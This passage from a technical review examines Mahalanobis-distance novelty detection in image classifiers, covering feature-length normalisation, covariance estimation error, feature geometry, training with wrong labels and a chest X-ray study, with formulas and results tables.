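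Training seems to affect the fit more than architecture does. Müller and Hein compared four Vision Transformers of identical design, and only one had feature norms about as uniform as the Gaussians predict. That model, augreg, was trained with a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. A related model, augreg2, started from the same pretrained network but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classified slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms varied widely. Averaged over five sets of novel images, the plain score had an FPR95 of 54.2% on augreg2 and 25.7% on augreg.

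### Tails and class variances

Müller and Hein also examined individual directions in feature space. They subtracted the class mean from each training example's features, measured the remainder along one direction, and made a quantile plot comparing the sorted values with a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would lie along a straight diagonal. The curves for SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, bent well away from the diagonal at the ends, while the curve for augreg stayed close to it.

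The plots pool all the classes, and pooling perfectly Gaussian classes with different variances also produces heavy tails. The plots are presented as evidence that individual classes are not Gaussian, but they cannot distinguish that from classes having different covariances.

For the shared covariance they used a separate measure. Let $\hat\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of class $c$ alone, and let

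$$A_c = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c - \hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top A_c u$ is the fraction by which the class's variance exceeds the shared variance, after a change of coordinates that makes the shared variance 1 everywhere. The measure is the average square of this fraction over all directions,

$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

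which they then average over the classes. If every class matched the shared covariance, the result would be 0. A class with one and a half times the shared variance in every direction would score 0.25.

SwinV2-B scored 0.26, so its class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about half. Augreg scored 0.05, so its typical difference is 22%. With about 1,280 Gaussian examples per class, sampling error would produce a score of only about 0.002, so it cannot explain either result.

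The measure mostly detects classes whose overall spread is larger or smaller than average, and barely detects differences in shape. Suppose a class has 50% more variance than the shared covariance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half. A random direction mixes both halves, so the excesses and shortfalls cancel, and the class scores about 0.0005. A low value therefore shows that the classes have about the same overall spread, but not that they have the same covariance.

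### How short feature vectors pass as familiar

In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors got higher Mahalanobis scores, whether they were familiar or novel. The detector therefore tended to miss novel images with short vectors and to wrongly flag familiar images from classes with long vectors. At the usual threshold, the wrongly flagged images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. A random 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would have come from about 920 classes.

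Müller and Hein tested the effect by multiplying the feature vectors of novel images by a constant and leaving those of familiar images unchanged. Doubling the vectors' length made every novel image detectable, while halving it made the detector accept them all as familiar. The detector still accepted them as the constant shrank to zero, where every novel image has the same all-zero vector.

They found this surprising because it contradicts the picture of tight clusters around the class means. But it could happen even with perfectly Gaussian features. With 1,024 features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the training examples to their own class means is exactly 1,024. If the squared distance from the all-zero vector to the nearest class mean is 400, that vector scores as more familiar than a typical training example. Almost no samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian fall near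 its centre, but the Mahalanobis score only flags inputs that are too far out. Uneven norms make this worse, because classes with long vectors inflate the shared covariance, which shrinks the distances for everything else.

This also explains why the plain score often accepts even all-black images and other images of a single colour, which produce weak activations in most networks and so have short feature vectors. But in many of the networks, the novel photographs in NINCO had longer vectors than ImageNet's own, so a short vector is not a reliable sign of novelty either.

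### Scaling every vector to length one

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new input's feature vector. Müller and Hein call this detector Mahalanobis++. Vectors that all have length one cannot be exactly Gaussian, but the difference is slight in high dimensions, where the lengths of Gaussian vectors hardly vary.

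After normalisation, the quantile plots moved closer to the diagonal and SwinV2-B's variance measure fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The model's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 public ImageNet networks on five sets of novel inputs, two of near novelty and three of far novelty. The table gives the average FPR95 over all 44 networks.

| Score | All five sets | Near | Far |
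|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length one | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |

Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 networks, and the normalised score was the best of 16 methods on 30 of them. The average gain was 7.6 points, or 6.6 without one ResNet-50 that improved from 95.5% to 44.5%. That network was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together. The nearest-neighbour method also uses vectors of length one but did much worse, so removing length is not enough by itself, and the covariance still contributes a great deal.

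Two of the three exceptions are Vision Transformers trained with augreg, whose norms were already well behaved. Normalising raised their FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose overall FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near novelty but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far novelty. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. In these networks, the length of the feature vector probably helps to identify far novelty, and normalising removes that information.

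Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. SwinV2-B failed 10 tests with the plain score and none after normalisation, and a Vision Transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, went from 14 failures to none. But in the full results in their appendix, 20 of the 39 networks still failed at least one test after normalisation. A ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet went from 16 failures to 15, while the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k went from 4 to none. Short vectors evidently aren't the only reason such images pass.

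### The mixture in the comparison

One of the 16 methods, labeled "GMN" in the tables, fits a Gaussian mixture to feature vectors normalized to length one. Its average FPR95 was 56.3%, worse than softmax confidence. The paper's appendix gives neither the number of Gaussians nor the form of their covariances, so it is unclear whether this result shows how well a richer Gaussian model would do. The appendix cites Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance. If Müller and Hein did the same, the result is evidence against separate covariances on ImageNet but does not test the use of several Gaussians per class.

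The shortage of examples per class may be to blame for the poor result.

### Covariances estimated from too few examples

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied the effects of such a shortage with simulated data. They drew 5,000 training points and 5,000 test points from the same Gaussian, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and measured how far both groups lay from the fit. The more dimensions the data had, the further out the test points lay compared with the training points.

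The size of the effect follows from standard theory. With $n$ training points and $d$ features, the squared distance averages $d$ for the training points, but for new points it averages

$$d\,\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}$$

When a covariance is estimated from 5,000 points with 2,000 features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of new points is about 3,340 instead of 2,000. For a single ImageNet class with 1,280 examples and 1,024 features, the average squared distance would be five times as large for new images of the class as for the training images. Sharing one covariance across all 1,000 classes increases the number of examples to about 1.28 million and reduces the excess to about 0.2%. Sharing is therefore useful even when the classes' true covariances differ.

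The excess does no harm by itself if the threshold comes from held-out familiar images. But errors in the inverse covariance also add noise to every score, which can hide novel inputs that lie close to a class. In 2,000 dimensions, Maciejewski and colleagues placed novel points 8 standard deviations from the familiar mean. The score barely separated them from familiar test points when the Gaussian was fitted to 5,000 examples, but did better with 50,000. When the novel points were 32 standard deviations away, the errors no longer mattered.

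The minimum covariance determinant estimator, which RoG relies on to resist wrong labels, made the excess larger, even with more than five examples per feature. This is unsurprising, since the estimator discards up to half of the data.

In the most dramatic simulation, with two classes of 1,000 examples each and 2,000 features, the Mahalanobis score with a shared covariance had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. But the example is extreme, because 2,000 examples cannot give an invertible covariance for 2,000 features once two class means have been subtracted.

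Results on real features were more mixed. Maciejewski and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs. "Scaled Euclidean" divides each feature by its standard deviation within the class but ignores correlations.

| Familiar and novel data | Euclidean | Scaled Euclidean | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Local outlier factor |
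|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

They say that no distance is always best, and they attribute the Mahalanobis score's weakness on near novelty to estimation error. Their own measurements fit that explanation poorly. In the ResNet-101, sharing the covariance shrank the gap between training and test distances, expressed as a test statistic, from 40.1 to 8.8, so the shared covariance had a much smaller estimation error. But it did worst of the five methods on both tests of near novelty, and plain Euclidean distance, which estimates no variances, was at or near the top.

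### What each direction contributes

If neither estimation error nor uneven length fully explains the differences between networks, something else about the features must matter. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, looked for it in a range of pretrained image networks, mostly transformers. Like Ren and colleagues, they first split the Mahalanobis score by direction. They calculated how much more each direction added, on average, to the scores of novel images than to those of familiar ones. They then recomputed the FPR95 using only some of the directions, starting from either end of the list.

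A large average difference did not guarantee good detection. Of two versions of the transformer BEiTv2, the one fine-tuned on ImageNet showed larger average differences than the one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but it detected novel images no better, and sometimes worse. The average doesn't measure how much the contributions vary from image to image, and the overlap between familiar and novel scores depends on that variation.

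The useful directions also differed between networks. Some networks needed only a few, others needed nearly all, and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best with only the lower-variance half. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the signal in low-variance directions and Ren and colleagues in high-variance ones, largely because they tested different kinds of novelty. Here all the networks were tested on novel images from the same source, NINCO, so the network must matter too.

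### Predicting detection from the shape of the features

Janiak and colleagues next compared dozens of measurements of the familiar features with detection performance across networks. Two of them worked well in combination.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the data actually use around a given point. If points are spread along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^m$. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

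$$m = -\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

which they average over many images.

The within-class spectral slope describes how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next. They sort the variances of the shared covariance from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$$

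With a slope $s$ of −0.005 over 768 features, the largest variance on the fitted line is about 46 times the smallest. A steeper slope means that a class varies mainly along a few directions.

Their predictor is the product $m|s|$. Networks with a lower product had a lower FPR95, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for the plain Mahalanobis score and 0.72 for the relative one. The slides for the later version of the paper, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026), give the correlation as −0.85 but still state that a lower product goes with a lower FPR95, which would make the correlation positive. The minus sign probably comes from using the slope $s$, which is negative, instead of $|s|$, since the plots in the slides show negative products.

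The explanation that Janiak and colleagues offer does not match their predictor. They argue that features with few local dimensions need a steep slope to expose novel inputs, while a shallow one is enough for features with many. Few dimensions with a shallow slope would then be a bad combination, yet it gives the lowest product, which the predictor rates best. They also chose the product after trying many other measurements, so 0.85 probably overestimates how well it would do on new networks.

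### An adjustable amount of normalisation

Janiak and colleagues also generalised Müller and Hein's remedy by dividing each vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_b(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^b}$$

Setting $b=0$ leaves the vector unchanged, and $b=1$ gives it length one. Values in between reduce the differences in length. For example, $b=0.5$ changes lengths of 10 and 40 to about 3.2 and 6.3. Values above 1 reverse the order of the lengths, so $b=2$ changes 10 and 40 to 0.1 and 0.025. Negative values exaggerate the original differences.

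The best value of $b$ varied widely across networks and novel sets in a search from −2 to 2. To choose it without novel images, they compute $m|s|$ on familiar images for each value of $b$ and look for the most pronounced turning point away from the ends of the range. This is usually a peak, so their rule usually picks a value of $b$ that makes the product high, even though a low product is a good sign when comparing different networks. They acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not determine the one across values of $b$, but then the rule's success is no evidence that a low product makes features suitable for the score.

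Averaged over 12 transformers and five novel sets, the FPR95 was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with vectors of length one, and 35.3% with the chosen $b$. More than two thirds of the improvement from 36.0% to 35.3% came from two Vision Transformers trained with augreg, the kind Müller and Hein had found to be exceptions. Full normalisation made both about three points worse, while the chosen $b$ did about as well as no normalisation. Over a broader set of 21 networks, the averages were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%, in the same order. On one of these, a large EVA-02 transformer, the chosen $b$ gave 40.2%, worse than both no normalisation (37.0%) and length one (37.8%).

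To explain why the shape of the features matters, they write the Mahalanobis score as a product. If $\delta$ is the difference between an input's features and the class mean, then

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of $\|\delta\|^2$ that lies along direction $i$. A familiar image can therefore get a high score by being far from its class mean, or by differing from it in directions where the class hardly varies. The two partly offset each other in most networks. This is exact algebra, and it shows why length alone cannot account for the scores. Their formula for predicting the variation in familiar scores from local dimension and the variance spectrum was less successful. As $b$ changed within a network, its median rank correlation with the actual variation was about 0.54, and it differed greatly between networks.

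### Whether the better fit is what helps

Müller and Hein attribute the success of normalisation to a better Gaussian fit. Their best evidence is the augreg networks, whose features already fitted well and which gained nothing from normalisation. But besides making the features more nearly Gaussian, normalisation stops their length from dominating the score, which might help however well the Gaussians fit.

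Their tables give both a variance measure and an FPR95 for 11 networks, which allows a rough check. The table shows six of these networks. The two ConvNeXt networks differ in version as well as pretraining.

| Network | Variance measure, before and after | FPR95, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, augreg | 0.05, 0.05 | 25.7%, 28.3% |
| Vision Transformer, augreg2 | 0.14, 0.07 | 54.2%, 38.2% |
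| SwinV2-B | 0.26, 0.12 | 41.6%, 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B, pretrained | 0.24, 0.15 | 39.8%, 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained | 0.23, 0.18 | 25.0%, 21.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 0.22, 0.12 | 54.2%, 44.6% |

Before normalisation, ConvNeXtV2-B had one of the worst fits but the lowest FPR95, slightly below that of augreg, which had an excellent fit. Across all 11 networks, the correlation between the variance measure and FPR95 is only about 0.1 before normalisation and about −0.2 after it. The improvement in the measure within each network after normalisation has a correlation of 0.5 with the improvement in detection, but this drops to about 0.1 without augreg. Eleven networks are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the measure ignores most differences in shape, but there is little sign that a closer fit makes one network better than another at detecting novel inputs.

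Other results also show that detection can improve without a better fit. Li and colleagues improved detection on a ResNet-50 by moving the covariance toward the identity matrix, which made the Gaussians fit worse. Kim and Yoon improved it by adding a variance term to Mahalanobis++ that leaves the fitted Gaussians unchanged. Even with an ideal fit, the score would still accept inputs that lie too close to a class mean.

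The better Gaussian fit therefore seems mostly to accompany the improvement rather than cause it. The plain score does badly when feature vectors vary in length for reasons unrelated to novelty, and that variation also produces heavy tails and unequal class variances. Checking the norms of the training features is still worthwhile because it is very easy and can show when the plain score may fail. A more direct test of the cause would be to make the values along each direction normally distributed while keeping long vectors long. If that helped as much as normalisation does, the better fit would explain more of the improvement.

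## Whether wrong labels leave the classes separable

RoG can work only if the correctly labelled examples of each class still cluster after training. Wrong labels distort the Gaussians, and they also distort the features because the network trains on the same labels. Statistical theory covers only the distortion of the Gaussians, since it takes the features as given.

### When discriminant analysis survives wrong labels

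In 1966 the statistician P. A. Lachenbruch showed that linear discriminant analysis tolerates random label errors when two classes are equally common. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, call this robustness "very much the exception rather than the rule". They study two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, in which every label flips with the same probability $\rho$, below one half. Write $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$ for the gap between the true means. With equally common classes and plenty of data, the ordinary estimates approach

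$$\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_0 = (1-2\rho)\,\delta, \qquad \tilde\Sigma = \Sigma + \rho(1-\rho)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The smaller gap and the stretched covariance don't tilt the boundary or move its midpoint. An ordinary fit without outlier removal therefore approaches the best possible classifier even at 40% noise, though it needs more data.

When the classes differ in size, the boundary keeps its direction but shifts. In one of Cannings and colleagues' examples, one class is nine times as common as the other, and 30% of labels flip. The class means are at −1 for the common class and 1 for the rare class on the horizontal axis, and the variance is 1. Correctly labelled members of the rare class make up 7% of the data, while mislabelled members of the common class make up 27%, so 79% of the examples labelled "rare" belong to the common class. The mean of the examples labelled "rare" therefore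 moves from 1 to −0.59, while the mean of those labelled "common" moves from −1 to −0.91.

According to the theorem, the boundary moves from 1.10 to 2.02. The error rate rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, but the share of the rare class that the classifier recognises falls from 46.1% to 15.5%. For any unequal class proportions and noise rate, the shifts cancel at exactly one distance between the classes. Removing outliers would not help here, because the most compact half of the examples labelled "rare" would consist of examples from the common class.

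Label errors that run mostly in one direction hurt classification even when the classes are equally common. Suppose the classes have means 0 and 4 and variance 1, and 40% of the first class is labeled as the second, with no errors the other way. An ordinary fit then puts the boundary at 0.45 instead of 2, so about a third of the first class falls on the wrong side, compared with 2% with correct labels.

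Nearest-neighbour classifiers are less sensitive to class proportions. If each label flips with probability $\rho < 1/2$, the probability of a class at any point moves toward one half but never crosses it, so a majority vote among enough neighbours still picks the right class. The vote is noisier, however, and Cannings and colleagues show that the part of the extra error due to random variation grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 6.25 at 30% noise.

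The tests of RoG with uniform noise used equally common classes, which favours an ordinary fit. With $C$ such classes and a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels, the gaps between the fitted means are multiplied by $1-\varepsilon C/(C-1)$, which leaves a third of each gap for ten classes at 60% noise. If the true means are equally far apart in units of the covariance, the boundaries do not move. Yet the accuracy of ordinary Gaussians on Lee and colleagues' DenseNet fell from 94% to 60%. Real features do not meet the theory's conditions exactly, but the wrong labels probably caused most of this loss by changing the features during training.

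### What happens to a memorised example

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks easily fit randomly labelled training data (recounted in Kim, Ko and colleagues, *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2021). The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn patterns shared by many examples and memorise exceptions later. This makes sense because thousands of correctly labelled lorries change the weights in similar ways, whereas few other examples change them in the same way as a lorry labelled "cat".

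Memorising a lorry mislabelled "cat" changes the lorry's features. Because the last layer is linear, the network can give the lorry a higher logit for "cat" than for "lorry" only if its features cross the boundary between the two classes. As training reduces the loss, the features move deeper into the cat region. The lorry then stops being an outlier among the cats, so an estimator that detects outliers will miss it.

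Once the network has memorised the lorries mislabelled as cats, their features lie close to the fitted mean for cats, so that mean may look normal. But among new images, a lorry that resembles a memorised one may land among the cats, and cats may scatter more widely than the training cats did, because the network adjusted its features to fit individual exceptions.

Wrong labels affect earlier layers less because the network can do much of the memorising in later ones. Lee and colleagues found that as noise increased, the accuracy of Gaussians fitted to earlier features stayed fairly stable, while accuracy on the penultimate features fell sharply. Combining several layers raised the DenseNet's accuracy at 60% noise from 60.1% to 69.8%, even with ordinary means and covariances. They also suggest that earlier layers do better because they have fewer features, which lets the robust estimator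 withstand more outliers. This effect is small, since with 5,000 examples per class, halving the features from 512 to 256 raises the breakdown point from 44.9% to 47.4%.

Stopping training early helps for a similar reason, since the network has by then learned the shared patterns but not fitted most of the exceptions. How early to stop depends on the kind of error. People mislabel ambiguous images more than clear ones, and networks seem to memorise these errors more readily than synthetic errors with the same overall rate, according to a benchmark cited in *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024).

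### Using features to clean the labels

Later methods mostly use features to decide which examples to train on, which prevents some of the memorisation. Kim and colleagues' method, FINE, handles the examples of one label at a time. It finds the direction $u$, a vector of length one, along which their features $z$ have the largest total squared projection, and scores each example by

$$(u^\top z)^2$$

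Correct examples should line up with $u$ and score high. FINE then fits a mixture of two Gaussians to these one-dimensional scores and keeps the examples that probably belong to the higher-scoring group. After a warm-up, it repeats the selection on every pass through the data and trains the network on the chosen examples. It never inverts a covariance matrix, so it avoids the difficulty that RoG's estimator has with 500 examples per class and 512 features.

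Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the error in $u$ for two Gaussian groups, one correct and one wrong. Let $\tau$ be the number of wrong examples per correct one, and $\theta$ the angle between the directions of the two groups. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

$$\frac{3\tau\cos\theta}{1-\tau(\sin\theta+3\cos\theta)}$$

where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible error. If the groups are perpendicular and correct examples are in the majority, the bound is 0. With 20% wrong labels and an angle of 60 degrees, it is 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing. So the theory offers little reassurance about classes that resemble each other, where people make most of their mistakes.

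Kim and colleagues also compared FINE with selecting examples by RoG's robust Mahalanobis distances. On both CIFAR sets, FINE had higher precision (the share of selected examples with correct labels) and higher recall (the share of correctly labeled examples that were selected). FINE is therefore a better filter, although RoG never retrains on the examples it selects.

The table gives test accuracies for several methods that select examples during training. TopoFilter uses nearest neighbours in feature space to discard isolated examples. Co-teaching normally selects examples by their loss, and the last column shows its results with FINE in place of that step.

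| Training labels | Plain | Co-teaching | TopoFilter | FINE | Co-teaching with FINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 53.8% | 66.3% | 46.8% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, flip 40% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, flip 40% | 42.7% | 47.7% | 56.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |

Plain training does well in the second row because this version of flip noise changes labels in only five of the ten classes. TopoFilter clearly beat Co-teaching on these CIFAR-100 tests but did worse than plain training under the heaviest CIFAR-10 noise, when most of a typical example's neighbours also have wrong labels.

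*LNL+K*, from 2023, extends FINE to cases where people know which class the wrong labels come from. It compares how well an example aligns with its labelled class and with that source class. Knowing the source class should help most with flip noise.

DivideMix, a widely used method, also fits a mixture of two Gaussians, but to the examples' training losses instead of their features. It then trains on the high-loss group as unlabelled data. This assumes that wrong labels cause high losses, which is no longer true once the network has memorised them. Kim and colleagues replaced the loss in DivideMix with FINE's feature-based score. On CIFAR-10 with 90% uniform noise, the best accuracy during training rose from 76.0% to 90.5%. At 20% to 80% noise, it changed by at most 0.3 points.

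*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (2026) combines disagreement among neighbours, distance to cluster centres and the course of training. The method caught at least 98% of the wrong labels on 100 ImageNet classes with 40% noise. That figure alone is weak evidence that the method works, because flagging every example would catch 100%. The experiments also used only uniform noise.

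### Features that never saw the wrong labels

A network pretrained on other data and then frozen cannot memorise the new labels. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in this setting, making 40% of the labels wrong raised the average distance within a labelled class only from 26.32 to 26.95, but reduced the distance between classes from 10.88 to 4.45. The images' features did not change, so the whole difference came from computing averages over the wrong groups, as in the two-class calculation.

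Selecting examples by their loss worked badly when label errors favoured particular classes. When this method kept about 60% of the examples, only 68.4% of them had correct labels. Checking whether a classifier trained on the features predicted the given label was more reliable. Its precision was 3 points lower with class-dependent noise than with uniform noise, compared with a 13-point drop for selection by loss.

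*An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) uses the simplest method, classifying each image by a weighted vote of its neighbours in the features of a large pretrained network. Its tests included small and badly imbalanced training sets. According to the theory, neighbour voting has its clearest advantage over an ordinary Gaussian fit when the classes are imbalanced. However, the frozen features must still distinguish the classes, and features from general pretraining may not separate one species of warbler from another.

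### Errors that people make

Three crowd workers labelled each image in CIFAR-10N. The error rate is 9% with the majority label, 17% with one of the three chosen at random, and 40% with a wrong label chosen whenever a worker gave one. In CIFAR-100N, 40% of the labels are wrong. Clothing1M contains photographs from shopping websites, divided into 14 classes such as "sweater" and "knitwear", and about 38% of its labels are wrong.

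*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10N labels of 61.8% with the standard loss and 75.3% with generalised cross-entropy, an older loss designed to resist noise by limiting the influence of examples whose labels the network gives low probability. On CIFAR-100N, the same change raised accuracy only from 49.7% to 51.6%. The two sets of labels have almost identical error rates, but with 100 classes, a wrong label is more likely to be a plausible one.

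Sample selection has also brought only limited gains on Clothing1M. In Kim and colleagues' tests, plain training reached 68.9%, FINE 72.9%, DivideMix 74.3%, and DivideMix with FINE 74.4%. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 80.2%, but it also uses some verified labels to guide its corrections. Those labels may account for much of the improvement, since people can choose between "sweater" and "knitwear" when the features don't separate the two.

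A Gaussian classifier fitted to the features of an ordinarily trained network is therefore unlikely to be competitive on human labeling errors. RoG made little difference after Co-teaching in Luo and colleagues' tests on such errors, so it is probably most useful as an addition that takes little computation, for a network that nobody can retrain. Other methods apply the underlying idea during training. *FedCova* (2026), designed for devices that train a network together without sharing their data, learns features whose covariances distinguish the classes.

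### Novelty detection after training on wrong labels

Wrong labels could affect the Mahalanobis score less than they affect accuracy, because the score works as long as familiar images stay close to some class mean. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving random labels to a growing share of CIFAR-10's training images. Their detector's AUROC stayed high, while softmax confidence and ODIN got worse. But they tested only one network on one dataset, and random errors spread evenly over equally common classes distort the fit least.

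Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a much broader test. They used four datasets with correct labels, six label sets with real errors, and two synthetic counterparts of each of those six with the same error rate. For each of these 22 label sets, they trained a ResNet, an MLP-Mixer and a small transformer from three random seeds. They saved each network twice, at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. They then tested 20 detectors on the resulting 396 classifiers, using seven sets of novel images.

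Even 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 lowered the median AUROC over all detectors and networks by more than five points. The table gives AUROCs for particular scores with correct labels and with real errors, which affected about 40% of the labels in each case. Each figure is for the best network found for that score and label set.

| Score | CIFAR-10, correct / wrong | CIFAR-100, correct / wrong | Clothing1M, correct / wrong |
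|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% / 86.7% | 80.1% / 75.0% | 87.1% / 91.0% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 92.6% / 83.0% | 84.9% / 77.5% | 95.4% / 95.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.9% / 84.0% | 83.3% / 76.0% | 75.8% / 71.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% / 86.3% | 83.3% / 75.7% | 85.3% / 85.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 91.3% / 82.5% | 79.9% / 70.9% | 77.6% / 66.0% |

The Mahalanobis score still beat softmax confidence, but on CIFAR-10 it lost about as many points as softmax confidence did, so the 2018 result was too optimistic. Scores that use features did best overall. The performance of the multi-layer version varied greatly with the network, and was often worse than chance on the MLP-Mixer and the transformer.

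These best-case figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, since people could not pick the best network without novel images to test on. They are also erratic, as the plain score on CIFAR-10 reached only 87.9% when people had mislabeled 9% of the images but 92.4% when they had mislabeled 17%. Its improvement on Clothing1M may likewise come more from the choice of network than from any benefit of wrong labels.

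Uniform label noise harmed most detectors more than real labeling errors did at the same rate, even though classification accuracy was similar. Errors spread evenly across all images make the network less confident about everything, so familiar images get confidence scores closer to those of novel ones. But for the Mahalanobis score, uniform noise was the least harmful of the three kinds of noise in some comparisons and the most harmful in others.

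### Misclassified images that look novel

Noisy training also produces more misclassified test images, and many detectors confuse these with novel ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made this visible by splitting the AUROC. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ measures how well the score separates correctly classified familiar images from novel ones, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ does the same for misclassified familiar images. Suppose these are 95% and 50%. At 95% accuracy the overall AUROC is 92.8%, and the weakness hardly shows. At 60% accuracy it is 77%, although the detector has not become any worse at either comparison.

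The median of $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ for softmax confidence was about 50%, no better than guessing, and it was no higher for more accurate classifiers. Only four detectors had a median of at least 60%: the plain Mahalanobis score, its version with several layers, ViM, and GRAM, which compares correlations between features across layers. No other detector had a median above 55%, including the relative Mahalanobis score, which is closer to a measure of confidence than the plain score is.

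This confusion may help someone who wants to withhold doubtful answers, because misclassified images are caught along with novel ones. But someone looking for new classes would have to sort through many images of known classes.

### Which data to use for the fit

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores worked better with means and covariances from the large, wrongly labelled training set than with those from a small set of verified labels. But the verified set for the CIFAR networks had only 1,000 images, and the ResNet has 512 features. With a covariance estimated from so few examples, the squared distances of new images from the training classes would average about twice those of the images used for the fit. The comparison shows that too little data can be worse than wrong labels, but showing that wrong labels are harmless would require verified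 and unverified sets of equal size.

Early stopping improved nearly all the detectors. Pretraining was not enough to protect them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further, with uniform label noise, on half of the classes in collections of birds and aircraft. They then tested the detectors with the other half as novel classes. The AUROC moved toward 50% as the noise increased, and also when the novel classes were more similar to the familiar ones. These networks were not frozen, so the further training could still adapt their features to the wrong labels.

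Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggested combining detectors with training methods that resist label noise. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) does this using a low-rank decomposition and a loss that corrects for label errors, and reports better detection than existing methods on several benchmarks.

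## Whether the method carries over to medical data, text and robots

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from photographs of everyday things, with photographs of other things as the novel inputs. Hospital X-rays, by contrast, all look much alike, and one may be novel because it shows a pacemaker or came from a new scanner, rather than because it belongs to a new class. Robots and language models differ even more from the photograph tests, since they often have no classes to fit Gaussians to.

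### Chest X-rays and the choice of layer

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested at what depth of a network the Mahalanobis score works best. Using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, they computed the score after every operation in an 18-layer ResNet, with a separate covariance for each class. In the first experiment, they trained the network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then pasted a grey square at a random position on held-out X-rays. The score detected the squares best in earlier layers and did poorly on the penultimate features. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and fitting the layer weights to one shape made the other harder to detect.

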